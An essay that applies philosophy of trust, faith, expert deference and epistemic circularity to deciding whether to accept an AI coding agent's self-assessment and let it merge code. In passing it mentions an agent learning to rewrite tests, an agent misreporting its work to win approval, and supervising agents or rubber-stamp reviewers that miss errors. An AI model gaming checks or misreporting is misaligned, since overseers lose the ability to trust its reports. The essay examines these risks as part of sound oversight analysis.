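# Should an AI System Judge Whether It Can Be Trusted? Faith in Algorithms and Their Verification

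## What it means to trust an AI system

People act on the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose workings they cannot follow. The central question about trust in AI is what, if anything, justifies them in doing so. Such reliance is already common. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) cites an estimate that about 9 per cent of US news articles are partly or wholly AI-generated, and it points to AI tutors, peer reviewers and scientists under development. AI systems also increasingly assess their own work, and those assessments can influence how much freedom the systems get. Whether anyone should accept such an assessment depends on what the system is assessing.

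### A coding agent asks to merge its work

A company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision. A developer asks it to speed up the customer login page. The agent edits forty lines, runs the program and posts a message saying that it is highly confident in work of this kind, that the change is safe, and that it would like to merge the change into the code customers use. Some teams require a person to approve the merge first, while others let the agent go ahead without approval.

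The statement of confidence is a self-report, a system's description of its own reliability, motives or confidence. The verdict on the forty lines is self-review, a system's assessment of its own work. If the agent decides on its own to merge the change, that is self-authorisation, a system's decision about what it may do without further approval.

An agent can report its confidence accurately and still be wrong about a particular change. If 95 per cent of the changes it rated at 95 per cent confidence have worked, that record does not show whether this change is among the 5 per cent that fail. The agent's review of its own code may also miss a fault for the same reason that the agent introduced it. If the agent misread the request as permission to keep customers logged in for a month, it will check its code against that misreading and find nothing wrong.

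Even if the review is right and the change is sound, the agent may have been wrong to merge it, perhaps because the company has promised its customers that a person approves every change to the login page. The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) treats trust as a relation with three places: one person trusts another with some particular thing, and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. However good his will, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents trusted him only with their child.

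A team can also permit the agent to act without believing what it says. It might let the agent correct spelling in the team's documentation while giving no weight to anything the agent writes about itself, since a bad correction does little harm and anyone can undo it.

### Why nobody can just read the program

A developer who doubted an ordinary program could open it and follow the instructions. This does not work for the coding agent, because it runs on a large language model. Developers build such a model by setting up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and running a training procedure that adjusts them until the model predicts text well across enormous quantities of writing and code. Further training then favours some outputs over others. An agent is a model with tools attached, so that the text it produces can open files and run commands. No programmer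 writes a rule telling the model to look for weak passwords. If the model does look for them, that behaviour is spread across parameters that the training procedure set.

As a result, the system is opaque, meaning that users, and often developers, cannot follow how it reaches its output. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023), the philosopher of science Inkeri Koskinen uses Paul Humphreys's distinction between ordinary and essential opacity. A process is opaque in the ordinary way to someone who does not know everything relevant about it, and study can remove this opacity. A process is *essentially* opaque when the person's own nature makes such knowledge impossible, for instance because the computation is too fast and too complex for a human mind. Koskinen holds that many AI applications are essentially opaque even to the people who developed them. One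 of her examples is a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that looks to a person like a psychedelic jumble of colours. When the patch appears anywhere in a photograph, image-recognition software labels the scene a toaster. Brown's team had a hypothesis about why this works, but the reason is still not entirely clear.

Researchers can partly get around this. Evaluation means testing how a model behaves on chosen tasks or scenarios. For example, researchers could give the coding agent a hundred old changes with known faults and count how many it catches. Interpretability means studying the model's internal computation to find what produces its behaviour. Many models also write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning text, before they answer. Developers can read this text, but it may not accurately reflect the computation. People hope to use these methods partly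 to learn about the system's alignment, the match between its goals and what its developers or users intend. A skilled system can still be misaligned, because an agent rewarded during training for passing tests might have learned to rewrite the tests.

### Good will, accountability and a climbing rope

To rely on a system is to act as if it will work, whatever one's attitude to it. A developer who merges an AI agent's code change while expecting trouble is relying on the agent, but hardly anyone would say that she trusts it. Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance.

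For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on another person's good will. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they depended on his routine and not on any kindness towards them. Trust in Baier's sense means accepting that another person could show you ill will, though you don't expect them to. Someone who trusts can therefore be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. People can go on relying on someone they no longer trust. After a poisoning scare, for example, they still buy food from the local shop, counting on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep it safe.

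If that is what trust is, software seems to be the wrong sort of thing to trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues this against a European Commission expert group that had called for "trustworthy AI". He breaks trust into five parts. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. That person may also feel betrayed by a failure, and believes the other acts from good will or a commitment to the relationship. AI can meet the first three conditions, but Ryan argues that it fails the last two because it feels nothing towards the people who depend on it and cannot bear responsibility for what it does.

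Some theorists think the first three are enough. Ryan replies that they have described prediction from past performance, which is reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His employees can predict his behavior, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, makes the same distinction in medicine and fears that trust between doctors and patients will suffer once patients have to rely on machines.

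Ryan restricted his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and one of his premises is now dated. He describes a machine's emotional responses as pre-defined and programmed, but nobody writes a language model's responses in advance. His point about responsibility does not depend on that premise. Nobody can sue a coding agent or dismiss it for negligence, so when the login page fails, the people who built, chose or approved the system must take the blame. Ryan worries that calling the agent trustworthy helps those people avoid responsibility, much as if a carmaker blamed a crash on the car's own decision.

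Koskinen reaches a similar conclusion by examining scientific practice. In much of modern science, no single researcher can check the whole of a joint result, so each has to trust that the others did not fake or botch their part. Peer review and record-keeping reduce the trust required, but they depend on honest reviewers and honest records. Scientists can also rely on instruments, as long as somebody understands each instrument and answers for it. No such person exists for an essentially opaque AI application, which leaves a gap in the chain of accountable people. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek propose that scientists may rely on opaque computations that consistently give good results when verified and tested. Koskinen accepts this as a description of what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

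Koskinen's standard may be too high. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it acts in the body, and a manufacturer can answer for a product on the strength of trials. But unlike a pill, an image classifier can contain value judgements. It might, in effect, accept more missed tumours in one group of patients in exchange for fewer false alarms in another, without anyone having decided that it should. A company that pays for the consequences still cannot explain why the choice was right, and Koskinen's kind of trust includes confidence that somebody could.

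A different tradition starts from the attitude of the person who trusts. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen observes that climbers speak of trusting a rope and earthquake survivors speak of the ground betraying them, and he thinks they are describing something real. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it at every step, and so does not trust it. On a pavement, the same person walks without thinking about the ground. For Nguyen, to trust a thing to do a job is to have stopped questioning whether it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform with a second disposition to deflect questions about whether it will. Trust comes in degrees, covers particular functions, and can be broken by strong enough reasons. People need it because they cannot think about everything. It is compatible with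 checking, since a climber can inspect a rope carefully and then give it no thought halfway up the wall.

Nguyen offers this as one form of trust alongside Baier's, not as a replacement. He also answers the suggestion that people who trust an object are really trusting its makers. A climber with an old rope cares about what that rope has been through, not about the manufacturer's intentions. In another of his examples, a memory researcher publishes paper after paper on how unreliable human memory is and still acts without hesitation on her own memory of when her doctor's appointment is. The example applies uncomfortably to AI, since an engineer could give talks on the failures of coding agents and still merge every change they make without reading it.

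For AI systems, the most useful sense of trust is reliance in which a person has largely stopped questioning whether the system performs. This definition describes what users do and does not require a view on whether a machine can have good will. Trust in this sense is close to faith, which is the willingness to act on a claim without seeking further evidence about it, and to deference, which is adopting a source's judgement in place of one's own.

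Nguyen's account explains what trust is but not when an AI system deserves it. *Caveat Usor*, a short abstract, applies his account to AI and adds a safeguard called epistemic vigilance, a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. A vigilant user responds to such signs but does not search for them, since searching would mean the user no longer trusts the system. This safeguard works well for a rope, because fraying is a visible sign, but less well for a language model, because a faulty change to a login page can come with the same tidy explanation as a sound one.

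Part of this dispute is about the word "trust", as Koskinen recognizes when she distinguishes whether a scientist can feel trust in an instrument from whether the scientist is justified in depending on it. The definition still has practical consequences. If trust requires someone accountable, no quantity of test results can supply it, and a company that wants its customers' trust has to name a person who answers for the agent. If trusting means ceasing to question, the issue becomes when a user may stop checking, and evidence can help settle that. The demand that companies name an accountable person holds under either definition.

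The older accounts also consider why someone behaves well, which matters for prediction. The employer who behaves well out of fear will do so for as long as the threat lasts. An observer who knows his record but not what produces it cannot predict what he will do once the law changes. Predicting how a machine will behave when its conditions change also requires knowing what produces its behavior, even if it has no feelings.

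### When trust is warranted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" broadly, for trust that is justified, well-grounded or plausible. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020), a computer science paper, gives a narrower definition. It starts with a "contract", which is whatever the person expects the system to uphold, such as correct answers or equal treatment of different groups. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy and accepts vulnerability to what it does. If she sees no risk, there is no trust. The contract has to be explicit, because a coding agent may be fit to correct spelling but not to edit the login page.

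Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A large budget tends to buy both a polished interface and a good model. But if a user trusts the model because of the interface, making the model worse would not change her trust, so it is unwarranted. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust a system, changing how good the system is, perhaps by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

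Trusting a reliable system for its confident tone is another version of the interface case. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) draws on earlier studies in which users treated fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even where it did not reflect accuracy. If the system became less reliable but kept its tone, such users would go on trusting it. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even though it causes no problems while the system stays reliable. Problems appear when the company replaces the model with a cheaper, less reliable one that writes in the same voice. Statistics on how often users accept correct answers and reject wrong ones would not reveal this weakness beforehand because, as Karnatak and colleagues note, a person can accept a correct answer either after examining the evidence or because of how it was presented.

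The opposite case, in which people trust an unreliable system after testing it carefully, is harder because the definition can be read in two ways. If trust is warranted only when trustworthiness causes it, this trust is unwarranted, because the system was not trustworthy. But Jacovi and colleagues also say that trust is warranted if changing the system's capability could change the trust. By that wording, the testers' trust is warranted, because a still worse system would have failed their tests. The paper's description of testing favours the stricter reading, since it says a sound evaluation guarantees that only a system capable of keeping the contract can pass. No finite set of tests can guarantee that, so a definition that requires it would treat people who tested carefully but were unlucky the same as people who tested carelessly.

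On a more workable definition, trust is warranted when it rests on evidence that the system would probably have failed to produce if it were untrustworthy. Confident prose is not such evidence, since a bad system can produce it as easily as a good one. Careful testing may be, and its strength can sometimes be calculated. Suppose the agent completes 50 independent trial changes without an error, and the trials resemble the work it will do. An agent that went wrong one time in ten would manage this about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), so the result is strong evidence against an error rate that high. An agent that went wrong one time in a hundred would manage it about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). If one error in ten would make the agent unfit for the job, the team's trust is warranted, even if this agent turns out to be a rare bad one that passed. If one in a hundred is already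 too many for a login page, the same 50 trials warrant very little trust.

The agent's own verdict that its change is safe has to meet the same standard. The developer needs to know how often the agent calls unsafe changes safe.

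## When it is rational to act without checking

It takes time to find out how often the agent calls unsafe changes safe, and to read the forty lines. At some point the developer has to merge the change or drop it, usually before she has examined all the evidence. Whether she is right to stop checking depends on how long further checking would take and whether it could change her decision.

### Faith as a decision to stop looking

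Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, defines faith by a person's attitude to further evidence, rejecting the common description of faith as believing something more firmly than the evidence allows. A person has faith that a claim X is true, expressed by an act A, if she does A, A takes a risk on X, and she prefers committing to A now over looking at more evidence before deciding. An act takes a risk on X when it is the better choice if X is true and some alternative is better if X is false. Merging the agent's change takes a risk on the change being safe, because keeping the old login page would be better if the change is faulty.

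Buchak separates faith from confidence with the example of Ann and Erin, who are each deciding whether to tell Dan a secret. Both put the probability that he will keep it at 0.9, and both have the same amount at stake. Ann simply tells him. Erin first asks a third party what Dan is like, and tells him only after that person advises her to. Only Ann acts on faith, although both began with the same evidence and confidence and both ended up telling him.

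Faith also doesn't require anyone to act as if she were certain. A person who treated a claim as certain would stake a million dollars on it to win a penny, and Buchak doubts that religious ethics would endorse that. Someone acting on faith typically knows that the act may turn out badly, so she can be full of doubts. This distinguishes faith from the unquestioning trust that Nguyen describes. She can also have faith for one purpose and lack it for another. In Buchak's example, a driver has faith that her car will start when she is going to work, but checks the engine or arranges other transport when she has to carry an organ to a hospital.

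Under this definition, a person can act on faith and still collect evidence, as long as the act does not depend on what they find. A churchgoer may search historical records for arguments that would persuade other people, while intending to be in church on Sunday whatever the records contain. Similarly, a developer who has already decided to merge might run a scan because the auditors want one on file, and she would still be acting on faith.

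### Why free evidence is usually worth having

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given many additional facts. Under the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both are correct relative to their evidence, so it was unclear why a gambler should bet using the one based on more evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out his proof step by step.

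Good worked with expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a person can choose among several acts now, or first make an observation that costs nothing. Write P(E) for the probability that the observation gives result E, and EU(A | E) for the expected utility of act A given that result. The two options are then worth:

Choosing now: the maximum over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A | E)

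Looking first: Σ P(E) × the maximum over A of EU(A | E)

Someone who looks before choosing can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of one act to cover them all. She can therefore never expect to do worse by looking first, and she expects to do better unless the same act would be best whatever she saw.

In the login page example, suppose merging a sound change gains 10, merging a faulty one loses 100, and merging nothing gives 0. If 95 per cent of such changes are sound, merging unchecked gains 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. With a perfect check that took no time or effort, the developer would merge only the sound changes and gain 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average.

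Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had reached similar results before Good. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the theorem to people who learn something without becoming certain of it. The theorem still assumes that the observation is free, that the person revises her probabilities correctly in light of the result and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and that looking does not change what the acts are worth.

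Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows how the theorem can fail even when the person reasons well. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography should not look up the villain first, because knowing the answer would spoil the novel. In another case, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. If you choose without evidence, you can expect to get the dollar. If someone passes you a note that is 90 per cent likely to name the right box, you will follow the note and expect only 90 cents. Cases like these are rare in code review, since reading forty lines of code does not change them.

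Good's theorem seems to leave little room for faith, because it implies that a person who maximises expected utility should look at free evidence that might change their decision. Buchak accepts this for such people but thinks others can be rational too. Two people may agree on how likely and how good each outcome is, but give different weight to the worst case. Buchak argues that someone who gives it extra weight can rationally refuse free evidence.

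Suppose, for example, that a cautious developer discounts good outcomes by squaring their probability, which is only one way to model caution. She values a gamble at the value of its bad outcome plus p² times the difference between the good and bad outcomes, where p is the probability of the good one. Of every 1,000 changes the agent makes, 995 are sound and 5 are faulty. A free scanner flags all 5 faulty changes and 80 of the sound ones.

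For this developer, merging without the scanner is worth −100 + 0.995² × 110 = 8.90. If she ran the scanner and it flagged the change, the probability that the change was sound would fall to 80 in 85. Merging would then be worth −100 + (80/85)² × 110 = −2.56, so she would drop the change. Running the scanner therefore gives her 10 with probability 0.915 and nothing otherwise, which she values at 0.915² × 10 = 8.37. By her own standard, she does better without the scanner, even though it is free. With it, she would drop 80 sound changes for every 5 faulty ones, which is the danger of misleading evidence that Buchak has in mind. A colleague who went by averages would merge flagged changes anyway, since each is still worth 3.53, so the scanner would neither help nor harm her.

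Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs object that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Buchak defends her view against them in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Even if Buchak is right, the exception matters more for a single momentous choice, such as whom to marry, than for a company that merges thousands of similar changes. The company's total will be close to the average result times the number of changes, so it has good reason to go by averages. The cautious developer also has a peculiar reason for leaving the scanner off. She could run it, ignore the flags and still have her 8.90, but she knows she would not ignore them.

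### What a check is worth

The more ordinary reason to skip a check is the delay it causes. Buchak imagines someone who must get ten critically injured patients to hospital and can take either a van that holds all ten but may not start, or a reliable car with room for one. If any delay would kill the patients, stopping to inspect the van means losing the chance to save them with it. Most checks do less harm, but they still take time and postpone whatever good the act would do.

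Suppose a perfect check of the login change reduces the payoff by 1, in the same units as before. The developer can merge the change without checking it, or check it first and merge only if it is sound.

| Share of changes that are sound | Merge unchecked | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 99.5% | 9.45 | 8.95 |

The check is well worth making at 95 per cent reliability, but at 99.5 per cent it costs more than it saves. The general rule follows from writing out both options, checking and not checking. Let e be the chance of error, G the gain from a sound change, L the loss from a faulty one and c the cost of the check.

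Merge unchecked: (1 − e)G − eL

Check first: (1 − e)G − c

The gain from sound changes is the same on both lines, so it cancels out. Checking is better when the chance of error times the loss exceeds the cost of the check (eL > c). With a loss of 100 and a cost of 1, checking is better when the error rate is above 1 per cent.

This rule applies only when merging unchecked is better than doing nothing. In the example, it no longer is once more than about 9 per cent of changes are faulty (10/110). The developer then has to compare checking with not using the agent's change at all, and checking is worthwhile as long as (1 − e)G exceeds c. In the example, this holds when more than one change in ten is sound. Below that, reviewing the agent's work is not worth the time.

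Real checks miss some errors. A check that catches a share d of them saves edL instead of eL, so it is worth making only when edL exceeds c. At an error rate of 1.5 per cent and c = 1, a perfect check saves 1.5 and is worth making, but one that catches half the errors saves 0.75 and is not. A check that also rejects a share f of the sound changes loses the gains from those changes, so it is worth making only when edL exceeds c + (1 − e)fG. These formulas assume that every error causes the same loss, but a reviewer who finds nine spelling mistakes and misses the fault that keeps customers logged in for a month has prevented almost none of the loss, despite catching 90 per cent of the errors.

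The same arithmetic determines when to stop checking. Suppose the agent is right 95 per cent of the time and the developer uses a check that catches 80 per cent of errors. About 1.04 per cent of the changes that pass are still faulty. Repeating the check would cost 1 per change and save about 0.83, even if its misses were independent of the first check's. She should therefore merge after one check and accept the remaining errors.

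The decision depends on e, which the developer cannot work out from the change in front of her. She needs a record of how often such changes turned out to be sound, and somebody had to check them to produce it. Failures after merging also add to the record, but only once the damage is done, and a fault that no customer complains about may never get into it. A developer who has never checked anything and assumes 99.5 per cent reliability is guessing. If she is right, she should skip the check, but if the true figure is 95 per cent, each skipped check leaves her worse off by 4 on average.

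Early checks are also worth more than the rule for a single change implies, because their results inform later decisions. Suppose the developer thinks it 90 per cent likely that the agent errs once in 200 changes and 10 per cent likely that it errs once in 20. Her overall estimate of the chance of error is 0.95 per cent, just under the dividing line, so for a single change she should skip the perfect check. Over 1,000 changes, the expected cost is 950 if she skips every check and 1,000 if she checks every change. If she checks the first 100 and continues only if she finds two or more errors, the expected cost falls to about 645.

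Buchak reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The more evidence a person already has for a claim, the less likely one more piece is to overturn it, and the less she can expect to gain by waiting for that piece. Faith is therefore more likely to be rational when it follows a long search for evidence.

### Relying on other people's checks

The developer need not have made those checks herself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. In many fields he could not get it even with unlimited time. He struggled with freshman calculus and suspects he could never learn to follow the case for relativity.

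Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational because one person can have good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons for them. A patient who cannot interpret a heart trace can have good reason to think that her cardiologist can. She might check on the cardiologist by asking other doctors, but then she is relying on them. If she insisted on working everything out for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less tested than the ones she gave up. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, and that a layperson should usually defer to those she recognizes as experts.

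The rule about checking helps explain this advice. Suppose a shop owner who has never studied programming reads the agent's forty lines of code. The time she spends is worth 5, and she has a 10 per cent chance of spotting an error. At an error rate of 5 per cent, her check saves 0.5 on average. An engineer who charges 3 and catches 90 per cent of errors saves 4.5 on average. The owner should therefore hire the engineer instead of checking the code herself.

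Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper on charmed particles with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper, and none of them, being experimentalists, could have revised the theory as the result might require. If knowing something requires having the evidence for it yourself, then nobody knew that the paper's findings were true. Hardwig thinks we should either accept that people can know things second-hand or say that the group knows something that none of its members knows.

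He also oddly claims that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the belief itself, because learning that an expert has evidence for a claim does not strengthen the case for it. Learning this does add to her own evidence, even if it may not add to the total evidence in the world. If a careful cardiologist would probably not call a dangerous heartbeat harmless, her judgment that a patient's heartbeat is harmless gives the patient good reason to go home.

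Hardwig requires, however, that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics collaboration, somebody knew how each number was produced. According to Koskinen, nobody understands an opaque image classifier well enough to answer for it, so the chain may end with an engineer who knows only that it was right on most test images. The requirement is easier to meet for the coding agent, because an engineer can read the forty lines and judge them regardless of what produced them.

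### Rivals, records and sanctions

A natural reply to Hardwig is that people do not defer to experts blindly. Experts have rivals who are eager to expose their mistakes, they leave records that others can inspect, and they risk their careers if they cheat. If deference is reasonable because of these pressures, it matters whether AI systems face similar ones.

The pressures on human experts are weaker than the reply suggests. Hardwig writes that bias and bad faith matter less among scientific peers because colleagues will detect them, but he also observes that scientists do not repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it looks fishy. Experts' reasons can also go unrecorded. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a scheme in Virginia that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk nonviolent offenders. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation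 without writing down why. Stevenson and Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those they gave white defendants. The pattern came to light only in the aggregate, and no rule ensured that anyone could look up the reasons for a single sentence. In New Jersey, by contrast, a judge who decides a civil case without a jury must state findings and conclusions, and the state's Supreme Court has reversed a judgment because the judge did not explain how he arrived at a sum.

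The threat of sanctions is the weakest reason to trust an AI system without checking. An engineer reviewing code knows she can lose her job if she approves a faulty login page. A company can withdraw or retrain an AI agent after a failure, which may improve the next version. But any threat has to fall on the people who built or chose the agent, as Ryan's point about responsibility implies. Such a threat can still make the agent's work more reliable, provided those people can tell good work from bad.

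A team can have a second model vet the agent's requests, and Lumbroso notes that this is increasingly common, but the second model may not do what a scientific rival does. A good rival has both a motive to find mistakes and the competence to recognize them, whereas a second model may miss the same mistakes as the first. Lumbroso also worries about chains of agents that supervise one another. An agent that succeeds by getting approval learns what its supervisor will accept, which only approximates what the task requires. With several layers the errors accumulate, and a person at the top who sees only approvals has no sign of them.

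Human supervision may not be much of a check either. According to Lumbroso, several coding agents ask a person to approve commands whose consequences the person cannot realistically assess in the time available. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that the person would have given whatever the content. Under the rule above, such a check takes time and catches nothing, so skipping it would remove only the appearance of oversight.

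AI systems can provide better records than people. A team can run the agent on hundreds of old changes in an afternoon, which no engineer would agree to do, although the resulting record may not carry over when the model is replaced. Lumbroso proposes also having the agent record, for every consequential choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. Suppose the agent logs customers out after an hour and writes that it would have allowed a month if nobody shared a computer. A reader who sees only this record predicts what the agent would do if the brief ruled out shared computers. Someone then tests this prediction by running the same model afresh, once on the original brief and once on the altered one, without showing it the record.

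If the agent still logs people out after an hour, the stated reason may not have affected its choice, or it may have had another good reason that the record left out. If it switches to a month, the record predicted the choice correctly, but that doesn't show that the choice was good or that customers actually share computers. Despite these limits, this is a check we can't run on a judge, because he can't decide the same case again without remembering the first time.

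## Whether a source can vouch for itself

Hardly anyone thinks a developer could find out whether an agent is trustworthy by asking it and believing the answer, though this would be much easier than testing its stated reasons by running it twice. Philosophers disagree about why it wouldn't work, and the explanation affects what else a developer may accept on the agent's word.

### Asking a man whether he is honest

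In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid remarked that it is absurd to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. Applied to an AI system, the argument goes like this:

1. We do not yet know whether the system is trustworthy.
2. Its statement that it is trustworthy supports that conclusion only if we have reason to believe the statement.
3. Our only reason to believe the statement would be that the system is trustworthy.
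4. So we have no reason to believe the statement, and it gives the conclusion no support.

The conclusion follows, but the second and third premises are doubtful. A statement can be evidence even if nobody believes it. If a man slurs "I'm perfectly sober", the slurring is good evidence that he is drunk. A listener can also have reason to believe a statement without relying on the speaker's general good character, for example if someone has checked a hundred earlier statements of the same kind and found 98 of them true.

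The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains Reid's remark differently, saying that the man would call himself honest whether he was or not. This objection is about degree rather than circular reasoning, since it depends on how much more often honest people call themselves honest than dishonest people do.

Reid was criticizing Descartes, who had tried to prove by reasoning that human reason can be trusted. Reid pointed out that anyone who follows such a proof is already trusting their reason. He still thought people had to trust it until God gave them new faculties to judge the old ones. The developer is in a better position with her coding agent, because she can examine its work without using the agent.

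### Confirming a fuel gauge by reading it

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines what goes wrong when people use a source to establish that the same source is reliable. Suppose someone collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, finds that 97 per cent were true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. He had to rely on the senses to check those beliefs. To find out whether there was a goldfinch outside the window, for example, he had to look, look at a photograph, or ask someone who had looked.

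Anyone defending this argument's premises against repeated challenges would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of the senses. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. The premises themselves don't mention that reliability, so the argument doesn't assume its conclusion as crudely as "it is so, therefore it is so" does.

Alston thinks an argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion. On many theories of knowledge, a person who seems to see a tree is justified in believing there is one, provided she has no reason to doubt it, without first establishing that her eyes work. If so, the premises of the track-record argument can be justified, and they can support the conclusion. But the argument cannot persuade someone who truly doubts the senses, since he will doubt the premises too. In later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston admitted that this achieves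 little. A crystal-ball gazer can also say that if crystal balls are reliable, their record shows it.

Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example of Roxanne makes the problem harder to dismiss. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works well, but she has no evidence that it does and no other way to tell how much fuel is in the tank. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she again concludes that it was right. After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and infers that it is reliable. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

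Roxanne has learned nothing about whether the gauge works, because she would have given it a perfect score even if it had been broken. This is a fault even though nobody in the story doubts the gauge, so the problem isn't just that her argument would fail to persuade a doubter. A developer would make the same mistake if she asked the agent whether each of its last hundred changes was safe and counted each yes as a success. A less obvious version is a dashboard that calculates the agent's success rate from the agent's own reports that tasks are complete.

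Stewart Cohen argues that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. Such theories make knowledge of reliability too easy to get, since Roxanne could acquire it by glancing at her dashboard. But requiring her to know first that the source is reliable leads to a different problem, which Cohen (2010) describes for perception in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. We seem to need a justified belief that perception is reliable before we can trust what we perceive, yet perception seems to be our only way of justifying that belief.

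Philosophers have not agreed on a way out of this dilemma for perception. Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from that source. Perception may be basic, but a fuel gauge is not, because a mechanic can drain the tank and measure the fuel. A coding agent is not basic either, but a company could make it so in practice if the agent wrote the code, ran the tests and summarised the customers' complaints, and nobody looked at any other evidence.

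It is sometimes reasonable to assess a source by its own output. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a critical form of bootstrapping, in which a listener uses a witness's rich body of testimony to judge how reliable the witness is. Suppose a witness says the getaway car was parked outside the bank when he first saw it, and later says it was already moving. The listener can judge him less reliable without knowing whether either account is true. Roxanne's procedure could never have counted against the gauge. A developer can test an agent in the same way as the witness, by asking it to explain the same change several times and looking for contradictions. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence than contradictory ones, since an agent that misread the request could repeat its misreading every time.

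### Why self-assessment is not a special case

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that there is nothing especially wrong with asking a source about itself, though Reid's example suggests otherwise. In his view, Roxanne goes wrong on the first day by believing that the tank is full before she has any reason to think the gauge is reliable.

He argues that anyone who allows her this belief must also allow her the conclusion. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she is justified in believing that the gauge is right. If this holds on each of ten days, she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in those ten days. A broken gauge that picked at random among five readings would be right ten times in a row only about once in 10 million tries. So if she is justified in believing that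 the gauge made no errors, she can hardly stay undecided about whether it works.

Ten days are too few for small doubts about each day to add up to a serious one, as they do when an author believes every sentence in her book but expects a mistake somewhere. A gauge that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of ten days without error. Barnett concludes that Roxanne was not justified in believing the first reading. More generally, a person may not believe a source on any subject, including the source's own reliability, until she has reason to think it reliable.

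She should still take a doubtful source into account. Suppose she thinks a source is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing at random between yes and no. The chance that its next answer is right is then ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. If she has no other information about the weather and the source predicts rain, she should think rain 75 per cent likely, but no more likely than that.

Barnett's view is awkward for anyone who distrusts what an AI agent claims about itself but relies on its other messages. Suppose a developer ignores the agent's statement that it is highly reliable but accepts its statement that all the tests passed. If she has no evidence about the agent's reliability, she is no more entitled to believe the second statement than the first, so she should look at the test results herself.

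Usually, though, a developer has evidence about only some of an agent's work. Suppose people have checked a thousand of its spelling corrections and found almost all of them right, but nobody has checked its judgements about security. The developer can keep accepting the spelling corrections even if she doubts how well the agent understands security, because people have checked its spelling. But that record gives her little reason to believe the agent about security.

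Doubts about a source's honesty apply to more of what it says than doubts about its competence. If the developer suspects that the agent misreports its work to get it approved, she has reason to doubt every message that could affect approval, even on subjects the agent understands well. A thousand correctly spelled words would do little to reassure her, because the agent had nothing to gain by misspelling them.

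An agent's assessments of itself need their own track record for the same reason. If the agent has called 500 of its changes safe, and engineers who examined them agreed about 490, the developer has good reason to take its next assessment seriously. This is not circular, because the engineers did not rely on the agent's word. Self-assessments may also be less accurate than other judgements. Barnett notes that people tend to overrate their own abilities, though he sets this bias aside to examine circularity alone. Developers need to consider whether AI systems have a similar bias, which experiments can measure.

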